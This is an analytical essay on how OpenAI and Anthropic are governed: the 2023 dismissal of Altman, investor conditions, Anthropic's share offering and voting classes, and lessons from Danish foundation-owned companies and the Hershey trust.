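The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. As Stokel-Walker recounts, the firm traced the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. In a summary of the findings published in March 2024, OpenAI accepted that the old board had acted within its discretion but said Altman's conduct had not required his removal. WilmerHale had access to people and documents that outsiders lacked. However, Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

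The review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it sounds. The alleged omissions concerned product releases, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and the company's safety processes. Part-time directors learn about safety mainly from executives, so a board that does not trust its chief executive cannot oversee safety well, even if it has no worries about a particular model. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", which is compatible with the review's finding. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a board would fare if it dismissed a chief executive over a specific, well-documented danger.

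### The "amoral drift" argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 to describe how listed companies abandon social goals. Suppose a company avoids a profitable form of pollution, and a buyer who plans to start polluting offers shareholders a high price. Each shareholder may dislike the pollution but knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so most sell. A board that expects this may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep the buyer away.

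Because OpenAI had no public shareholders and no hostile buyer in 2023, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure on the company to employees and suppliers. A young AI company cannot afford to pay for scarce researchers and computing power entirely in cash, so it pays partly in shares. The employees and suppliers who receive these shares become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They want high profits, as other shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but neither protection helps against a mass resignation.

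According to the chapter, the same problem is likely at Anthropic, and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) probably would not have saved OpenAI's board. The chapter discusses linking employees' shares to safety targets, with an outside body such as Anthropic's Trust judging the results. Employees would then receive fewer shares if the company had serious accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a three-year award would give little incentive to someone whose work might cause harm in ten years. The company could instead borrow from investors who accept lower returns as long as it keeps to its mission, and use the money to pay staff in cash, but few investors are likely to lend enough.

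The argument explains well why a board with every formal power could still lose. It is weaker on the role of shares, which gave employees a reason to keep OpenAI valuable but not necessarily to keep Altman. If staff had believed that Murati could run the company and complete the share sale, the same financial interest would have encouraged them to stay. Microsoft's offer might have drawn many of them away even if they had owned no shares. The chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation, and suggests that the directors may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react.

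### Could better preparation have worked?

That misjudgment supports the simpler explanation that the board handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He relied heavily on what Murati told him and did not check it with the other people named in his memo. The board also appointed an interim chief executive who had not firmly agreed to defend its decision.

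A better-prepared board could have asked outside lawyers to check the evidence, secured a successor's public support, and given staff a fuller explanation on the first day. It could also have promised employees that the share sale would go ahead, if the buyers agreed. The first two days mattered most, because employees had not yet seen how many colleagues would leave and Nadella had not yet offered them all jobs.

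Preparation would also have been risky. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Any lawyer, executive or investor the directors consulted might have told Altman, who could then have rallied support before the vote. The directors had only the four votes they needed, so losing one would have ended the attempt.

A fuller explanation might not have been enough either. Sutskever and Murati knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. By then, employees' opinion of Altman mattered less than their expectation that everyone else would leave. Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances considerably before that expectation took hold, but there is little reason to think a clearer statement on Monday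 would have saved the board.

The directors could still have refused to give in. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. A nonprofit whose goal is to benefit humanity may be right to let its company fail. But most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no mission-driven board could have stopped them.

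Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* objects to the directors' power itself, arguing that self-appointed guardians of a mission can harm both investors and the mission. A mass move of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft would have harmed both. This does not show that the directors should have had less power, because an ordinary board can also dismiss a popular founder and lose its staff. But ordinary directors usually have the support of major investors when they dismiss a founder, whereas OpenAI's directors did not.

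### Who could dismiss a chief executive now

The table compares the 2023 board with the current boards, assuming that OpenAI Group still has nine directors, every seat is filled, every director attends, and the default majority rule applies.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI Group, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who dismisses the chief executive | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
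| Votes needed | 4 of 6 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Who can take away his board seat | The nonprofit's directors | The OpenAI Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders | The co-founders, through the general vote |
| Who can remove the directors who dismissed him | Only the nonprofit's directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within yearly limits | The Trust for its four, the co-founders for the other three |

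At OpenAI, the dispute would probably continue on the Foundation's board. Suppose the company's directors dismissed Altman by five votes to three, with Altman not voting. All the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's 11-member board, along with Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. If Kolter and Christiano both wanted Altman back, the Foundation would split five to five and the dismissal would stand. If one of the five then changed sides, as Sutskever did, a majority would favor replacing the company directors who still opposed Altman's return. If Kolter and Christiano supported the dismissal instead, the majority for it would be seven to three and much harder to overturn.

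Shareholders can now retaliate formally, which they could not do in 2023, but the yearly limit on removals makes this slow. Microsoft and the employees would get results faster by repeating what they did then.

If Anthropic dismissed Dario Amodei as CEO, he could keep his board seat with the co-founders' support and argue for his return at every meeting. OpenAI's board avoided this problem in 2023 by removing Altman as both CEO and director.

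### The pressures that remain

Employees have more money at stake than in 2023. Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, more than ten times the price in the Thrive sale. Once a stock market listing lets employees sell their shares whenever they like, a dismissal no longer threatens a single, long-awaited sale. But any damage would lower the share price within minutes, and employees who still held a lot of stock would lose money before the board had fully explained its decision.

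A stock market listing does little to make a board explain why it dismissed a chief executive. American rules require a listed company to report the departure within four business days, but not to give the reasons. Anthropic's directors could therefore publish a statement as vague as OpenAI's.

Rivals can still hire a company's staff, and skilled AI researchers remain scarce. Amazon and Google are in a position similar to Microsoft's in 2023, since they own large stakes in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and could employ its researchers. Their lack of a general vote would matter little in a crisis. Having two such suppliers helps Anthropic, because it would not depend on the goodwill of one. OpenAI has added suppliers since 2023, so Microsoft alone probably has less power over it.

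Anthropic's directors would face another problem that OpenAI's did not. Seven co-founders control the general vote, and several hold senior posts. If they refused to serve under a new chief executive, the board might have to bring in an outsider, as OpenAI did with Shear, and many employees would probably follow the founders. Employees formally vote only on the designated director's seat, but they can resign over any decision the board makes.

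Directors can prepare for a dispute by agreeing on an emergency successor, getting to know senior staff without the chief executive present, and deciding which outside lawyers would examine a complaint. Boards routinely plan for a chief executive's sudden death or illness, so these steps need not signal distrust. OpenAI's shared directors are well placed to take them because they know the company. Anthropic's Trust directors would need to make more effort to meet employees below the founders. Those employees could judge whether a successor could keep the staff together.

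## What investors asked for and what they accepted

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors frantically asked Brian Israel, a lawyer at the company, whether the same thing could happen there, according to Time. If outside control of the board frightens investors, one would expect them to refuse to invest, pay less, or demand changes first. OpenAI's investors did demand changes but eventually accepted less than they seemed to be asking for.

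### The conditions on OpenAI's funding

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, it had two years to become a more conventional for-profit company. The reports differed on whether, if it missed that deadline, investors could ask for their money back or their investment would turn into debt.

The next round had a shorter deadline and more money at stake. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion in December. If OpenAI did not restructure by December 31, the second installment could shrink to $10 billion, halving the total.

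| Round | Amount | OpenAI's valuation | Condition on restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Within two years, or investors could reclaim their money |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | By the end of 2025, or the total could fall to $20 billion |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Already complete |

In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024), OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of capital it needed. The 2025 restructuring gave them the conventional equity and removed the caps on their returns. Under the old structure, OpenAI's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Such a cap matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, but that possibility is much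 of what investors in an AI company are paying for.

In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and Altman told reporters that he still expected SoftBank to invest the full amount. SoftBank did so after the restructuring closed that October. Investors received uncapped shares but no right to appoint a director. They might have preferred to end the nonprofit's control as well, but they did not withdraw when it stayed in place.

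Microsoft protected itself by contract. Under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, it kept rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. A large business partner can get much of what it wants through a contract, without a seat on the board.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, Chief Financial Officer Sarah Friar told employees (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 상장 내년으로 늦추나?*). The OpenAI Foundation chose every director at the time. Amazon had promised up to $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions that reportedly included a stock market listing. A listing would make it easier for Amazon to sell its shares but would not give it a say over the board.

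The funding rounds are strong evidence that a company can raise money from investors who cannot elect its board. They are weaker evidence about how this affects the price, because OpenAI's business was growing quickly throughout, and investors may still have paid less than they would have for the same company with an ordinary board.

### Elon Musk's bid and control as a takeover defence

In February 2025, between those first two rounds, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which included control of OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the offer four days after it became public.

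If the board of an ordinary listed company rejects a bid, the bidder can appeal to the shareholders, who can sell their shares to the bidder or elect new directors who favor a sale. Musk's group could not do this, because only the nonprofit's directors could sell control and no shareholder could replace them. Those directors also had a duty to a charitable purpose, so they could turn down a high price if they thought the buyer would harm that purpose.

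Musk may have wanted to obstruct OpenAI as much as to buy it. He ran a competitor, xAI, and was already suing OpenAI. He told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned its plan to convert. But the offer put a public price on the nonprofit's control. At the October 2024 valuation, a 26% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $41 billion. After Musk's bid, the nonprofit's directors would have struggled to explain to the attorneys general why they had given up control for that amount. They eventually kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion, although most of the increase came from OpenAI's valuation rising to about $500 billion.

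The current structures are just as hard to take over. A buyer of every share the Foundation does not own would hold about three-quarters of OpenAI Group and still could not appoint a director. At Anthropic, a buyer of every Class A share the co-founders do not own would have about 42% of the general vote. The co-founders would still decide three board seats through their Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would fill the other four.

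Buyers usually pay well above the market price for a whole company, and shareholders lose the chance of that premium if such defences stop anyone from taking over without the controlling body's agreement. The loss is probably small for Anthropic and OpenAI, because few companies could afford either one and competition authorities would closely examine most of those that could. Shareholders have more reason to worry that executives will be slower to fix their mistakes if a takeover cannot displace them.

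### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, after the Trust had gained the right to a board majority. Before the November share offering, Anthropic asked existing shareholders to give up still more influence by approving extra votes for its founders (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Two people familiar with the plans said the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure (The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Shareholders had a good reason to agree, because a listing would give them a market for their stock.

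Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on November 18. Trading began the next day, and the offering closed on November 20.

| Sale | Shares | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares in the public offering | 1.127 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Class N shares in a private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1.44 billion | $119.5 billion |

Existing shareholders sold about 2% of the Class A shares in the offering, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83 a share for Class N shares, which have no general vote, the same price the public paid for voting shares.

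The equal prices of Class A and Class N shares are weak evidence of what investors would pay for votes that could change a result. Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the two classes should have about the same resale value. A Class A vote also has little practical use while the founders hold a majority.

The private sale is also weaker evidence of new demand than its size suggests. Zinner found that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount. AMD's $2.5 billion likewise counted toward an earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion. The two companies had therefore already agreed to provide nearly half of the $26 billion if certain conditions were met. Several buyers also have supply contracts with Anthropic, covering matters such as unpaid rent and delivery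 milestones, that give them some protection ordinary shareholders lack.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and closed at $88.91 on the second. They fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). Anthropic's voting rules did not change during those two weeks, so they cannot explain the price swings.

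### What the prospectus told buyers

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic called its governance "novel" and directed readers to a separate group of risk factors about it. It also warned, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A votes would rarely change the result of a stockholder decision or a board election.

Buyers therefore knew they were getting almost no control, but they may have known less about how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make that sacrifice because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, some investors may have paid a high price because they expected the Trust's directors never to do anything expensive. The investors' reaction to the first costly delay would be better evidence of how much lost profit they will tolerate than the sale was.

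### Anthropic as a "controlled company"

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company is exempt from having a majority of independent directors and from leaving board nominations and executive pay to independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

The exemption is common among companies with a dominant founder, family or parent company. The reasoning is that someone who can elect the board has both the power and the incentive to supervise management. This fits a parent company that owns most of the stock better than it fits Anthropic, because Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Shareholders cannot count on them to watch costs or executive pay as closely as an owner would.

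Anthropic has made limited use of the exemption so far. The only example KSL mentions is Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. Most of Anthropic's directors at the time of the filing came from outside the company.

If the Trust's Class T share disappeared first, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would probably keep Anthropic a controlled company and preserve its exemption. If both special shares disappeared, Nasdaq would normally give the company a year to meet the ordinary requirements.

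### How analysts and governance advisers judged it

Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0. It expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any item on its scorecard. PitchBook did not yet know whether the founders would get special voting shares or whether the Trust would keep its position. It considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's.

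Other commentators focused on how the structure would work under pressure. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, instead asked whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

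Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include big pension funds, wants companies to end such arrangements within seven years of listing. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises funds on how to vote, generally recommends opposing directors at newly listed companies that set no such limit. The Anthropic founders' arrangement does not meet that standard, because the founders may end it after ten years but do not have to.

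Advice of this kind can embarrass Anthropic but cannot unseat anyone while the founders are united.

Investors' opposition also harms companies less than it used to. In 2017, the company that runs the S&P 500 stopped admitting new companies with multiple share classes, but it lifted the ban in 2023. Funds that track an index must buy shares in the companies it includes, even if the fund managers object to the voting rules.

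### Why a successful sale does not show that governance is costless

If Anthropic's structure reduced the value of its shares by 5%, the company could have sold them for about $87.40 without that structure, instead of $83. It could then have raised the same $93.5 billion by selling about 56 million fewer shares, leaving existing shareholders with a slightly larger part of the company. The actual sale would have looked like a great success even with that loss.

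An investor could measure the loss from accepting Anthropic's terms only by comparing it with an identical company that had an ordinary board, and no such company exists. OpenAI also has a separate body that chooses its directors, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta, which also develop advanced AI, hold most of the votes. Investors had few ways to get both a large stake in a leading AI developer and real voting power. Many probably accepted Anthropic's terms because they expected its growth to outweigh them.

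Anthropic also had a strong bargaining position. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Zinner reports commitments of about $70.7 billion due within a year and roughly $900 billion in total, but Anthropic still had enough cash to wait if investors had demanded control. A company in a weaker position might have had to give up the same structure.

Finance professor Jay Ritter's data appear to support special voting shares, though they may not settle the question. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one share class. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

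This doesn't prove that founder control helps, for two reasons. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on extra votes, so the company's promise may explain both the votes and the returns. Returns also don't measure a company's value, because the price buyers pay can already reflect the cost of founder control. If buyers expect it to cost them 5%, they can pay 5% less on the first day and then earn an ordinary return. Poor returns would mean that buyers had underestimated the cost, but shareholders can earn good returns even when founder control is costly.

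The harm may also appear later. Fried and Reiter support their warning about self-appointed guardians with the only earlier example they identify, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They conclude that the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission (LexBlog).

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Pension funds in several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream in the occupied territory.

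The example shows that shareholders can lose money over a dispute they had no part in. But it is only one case, and Unilever could sell the business over the independent board's objections. The Trust's four directors can outvote Anthropic's other directors if they all agree. This makes them less likely to be overruled in the same way, but it also makes a costly mistake harder for investors to reverse.

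### Do voting defences lower a company's value?

Economists have compared many companies that protect their boards from shareholders. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell counted how many of six protections each company had:

- a staggered board;
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws;
- a supermajority requirement for mergers;
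- a supermajority requirement for charter amendments;
- a "poison pill", which makes shares cheaper for everyone except a hostile buyer;
- a "golden parachute", which pays executives if a takeover costs them their jobs.

Companies with more of these protections had lower market values relative to their assets, and their shares earned lower returns from 1990 to 2003. But the low values may have led to the protections, because poorly performing companies may adopt them for fear of a takeover. Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang found in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (2013) that the link with returns disappeared after 2001, though protected companies still had lower values. They attributed the change to investors learning to take governance into account when they bought shares.

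Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe challenged the case against staggered boards in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017). They followed companies over several decades to see what happened when their boards changed. Adopting a staggered board did not appear to lower a company's value, and it was linked to higher value at companies that, like Anthropic, do a lot of research or depend on close relationships with employees, customers and suppliers. They suggested that a staggered board reassures those partners that a new owner will not suddenly abandon long-term projects.

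Two court rulings came closer to an experiment on how investors value staggered boards. In October 2010, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, to move up its annual meeting. The ruling would have made staggered boards easier to defeat at many companies, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed it the following month. Cohen and Wang found in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (2013) that share prices at the affected companies moved as if investors disliked staggered boards. Amihud and Stoyanov replied in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?* (2017) that the result depended on which companies the sample included.

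This research has limited relevance to Anthropic and OpenAI. Bebchuk and his co-authors excluded companies with dual-class shares from their sample because special votes can protect managers more strongly than any of the six provisions. Anthropic also plans to stagger its board only after the founders' share is gone. A supermajority rule also matters less when one share carries a majority of the votes.

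Research on dual-class companies is more relevant. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that such companies tended to be worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Anthropic's founders own roughly 9% of the company after the offering. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still control the general vote. This might worry an ordinary investor, since the founders would lose little if the share price fell. But it could help the mission, because they would also gain little from an unsafe release.

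*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies tended to start with higher valuations than similar single-class companies, but that this advantage faded and became a disadvantage roughly six to nine years after listing. A founder's vision may be worth most when a company is young, and the founder may keep control after it has become less valuable. If Anthropic follows this pattern, the disadvantage will not be visible in its share price until the 2030s.

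### Would the Foundation's rights survive a listing?

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for a share offering but had not decided on timing. It wrote that "it may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Friar told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner. 박 reports that she also called an offering just another round of fundraising and said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility.

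Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power to appoint and remove directors after a listing, and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights. OpenAI has not publicly given that assurance.

None of the known terms automatically ends the Foundation's rights when OpenAI goes public. American exchanges accept companies with unequal voting rights, as long as those companies do not later take votes away from existing public shareholders. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for any charter amendment that specifically harms the Foundation's control stock. The Foundation's directors could agree to give up some of its rights if banks or investors insisted, but they would have to notify California's attorney general before any material reduction in those rights.

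The offering itself would barely weaken the Foundation's position in a shareholder vote to remove directors. If the Foundation has about 24% of the votes now and OpenAI sells new voting stock equal to 7% of its existing stock, the Foundation's share would fall to about 22%. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take roughly 86% of the other votes, down from 88%.

OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company too, because the Foundation elects the whole board. But it has less freedom than Anthropic to use the exemption, since its agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of independent directors, and committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations.

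Public investors in OpenAI would also have to accept the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the SSC's power to stop a release, neither of which Anthropic's investors had to accept. Anthropic's offering is therefore an imperfect guide to the price OpenAI could get. Buyers might demand a discount for these rules, or they might decide the rules will cost them very little because the committee has seldom formally delayed a model.

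## What older foundation-controlled companies show

In Denmark, nonprofit foundations have controlled large companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882, and the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk have similar owners. Industrial foundations, as these owners are called, usually get their shares from a founder who wants the business to outlive him. Their directors mostly choose their own successors, receive fixed fees and cannot be voted out by shareholders. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) point out in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that standard economic theory predicts such companies will do badly, because nobody with money at stake can dismiss the people in charge.

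Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are in much the same position. Their arrangements are too new to have much of a track record, but the Danish companies have a long one.

### Profits, debt and survival

Foundation-owned companies have mostly not had the poor profits that were predicted. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. Most later studies find that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, and those in Denmark have had steadier earnings. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but requires good governance "that cannot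 be taken for granted".

Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons not to read too much into the profit figures:

- Foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable companies, which then drop out of the comparison. Foundations can refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in it.
- A foundation that cannot easily raise money may back only its best projects. Its average return then looks high even if it passes up other good investments.
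- Small foundation-owned companies tend to earn less than their peers, while large ones earn more.

The evidence on stability is stronger. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) tracks 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 other Danish companies.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
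| Share of assets financed by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |

Even after adjusting for size, industry and profits, the researchers found that foundation-owned companies relied less on debt, by 11 percentage points compared with all other companies and 6 points compared with family-owned ones. Top managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, but this difference disappeared after a loss-making year, so foundation ownership does not seem to protect managers when their companies lose money.

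The survival figures partly reflect which companies get foundation owners. Founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so businesses that failed young never enter the foundation-owned group. Comparing survival only after age 30 avoids this problem, but founders may still choose foundations for companies that were already stable. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, family-owned companies were no more likely than foundation-owned ones to close or be taken over, so the survival advantage may come from having a committed owner of either kind.

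Survival is also a poor test of whether an AI company has kept to its mission. Many Danish foundations exist mainly to preserve a company. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical, puts continuing the business first and charity second. Anthropic's and OpenAI's missions could require them to hold back a profitable product, so either company could survive for a century and still fail its mission.

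### How many directors the two boards should share

Hansmann and Thomsen also compared 110 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 by how many people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. Companies with no more than two shared directors earned an average of 6.4% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those with three or more.

Returns were highest when at least one of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter of them, also sat on the company's board. On an average foundation board of six, that meant one or two people. Companies with no shared directors earned less than average, but they made up only 7% of the sample, or about eight companies.

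One or two shared directors can keep the foundation informed, while the foundation's other directors can judge the company's leaders without judging themselves. The researchers combined six features into an index of foundation governance, including separation between the two boards, outside shareholders and a separate office for the foundation. Each extra point on the index was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies with high scores also replaced their chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor, which may help explain their better results.

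These are correlations, and the researchers think the gap in returns is too large to come from board structure alone. A profitable company can more easily afford outside directors and separate offices, so profit may explain some of the differences in governance. To test this, they calculated 1998 index scores for 84 of the foundations. Those scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. That makes reverse causation less likely, though a single year's profits are an unreliable measure.

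Two other results weaken the case for board separation in particular. When the researchers tested all six features side by side, separation had no statistically significant effect of its own. The index was also no longer linked to profits when they looked only at changes within each company over time. But few companies changed their structure during those years, so this test was unlikely to detect an effect.

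Foundation control worked less well at Denmark's savings banks. After 1988, 17 of them became companies under foundation control, and the law required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Only six survived to 2009. Some of the foundation-owned banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for poor oversight. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011. Many banks without foundations failed in that crisis too, and Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the results were also poor because these foundations had no admired founder whose wishes their directors felt bound to carry out.

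Neither AI company's board overlap is in the range where Danish companies did best. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, or 82%, also sit on the company's board, while none of Anthropic's trustees is a director of Anthropic. To reach that range, OpenAI would have to reduce its shared directors from nine to two, and Anthropic would have to give one trustee a board seat. The Danish study measured profit, though. Directors who can judge management objectively would probably protect a mission better too, but nobody has tested that on a comparable sample.

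### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but has 77% of the votes, according to Gronholt-Pedersen (2025). Employees elect some of the company's directors. Shareholders elect the rest by simple majority, so the Foundation can fill all of those seats even if every other shareholder objects.

Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company through its weight-loss drug Wegovy, then lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation and had once run the company, thought the board had reacted too slowly. Fortune (2025) reported that Sørensen joined the board as an observer when Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025.

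By October, the two boards could not agree on who should run the company's board. The existing directors wanted to add a few people with new skills, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would step down, citing the Foundation's majority of the votes. The only remaining directors were Kasim Kutay, who runs the Foundation's investment company, and four people elected by employees.

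Shareholders elected four new directors on November 14, including Sørensen as chair. A fifth candidate had withdrawn the day before for personal reasons (Novo Nordisk's *Candidate for the Board of Directors will not seek election* (2025)). After the election, Sørensen chaired both the Foundation and the company it controlled, and only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent.

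Other investors objected but could not change the result. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79% of the stock, announced that it would abstain (The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025)). Asianet Newsable reported that the California teachers' pension fund opposed Sørensen's appointment and that Institutional Shareholder Services recommended abstaining because minority shareholders had too little information and influence. Shareholders reelected Sørensen in March 2026 (Novo Nordisk (2026)).

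The Foundation alone decides who fills the shareholder-elected seats, but it has less power over the company's rules. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, a change to the articles of association, the Danish counterpart of a charter, needs two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the share capital represented at the meeting. The Foundation easily meets the first condition but owns only 28% of the capital. If every shareholder took part, it would need the holders of about 54% of the other shares to agree. It could change the articles alone only if holders of less than about 19% of the other shares took part.

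The shake-up at Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can intervene forcefully after decades as a quiet owner. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation will sacrifice profit for a mission, because a commercial recovery would serve all four of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated objectives. The first is to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research, and the others are to fund research, hospital work and humanitarian causes. The Foundation also left the new chief executive in place, so employees had no popular ousted leader to rally behind, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023.

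*Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen did. She saw the dispute as confirmation that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. She wants it to have the right advisers ready for a crisis and to make sure that Carlsberg's board understands any "red lines". Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that the affair could make international investors warier of foundation-owned companies.

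Schultz's approach would suit an appointing body at an AI company. Anthropic's trustees, for example, could tell directors in advance which risks would lead them to intervene, so that directors would not have to guess. Novo Nordisk also shows the limits of counting shared directors, because one person who chairs both boards has far more influence than an ordinary member of both.

### The Hershey sale that a court stopped

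The American chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his shares to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the Hershey company but had about 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carried ten votes each. More than half of the trust's wealth was in the company, so its board decided to sell the controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. When news of the plan broke in July, Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

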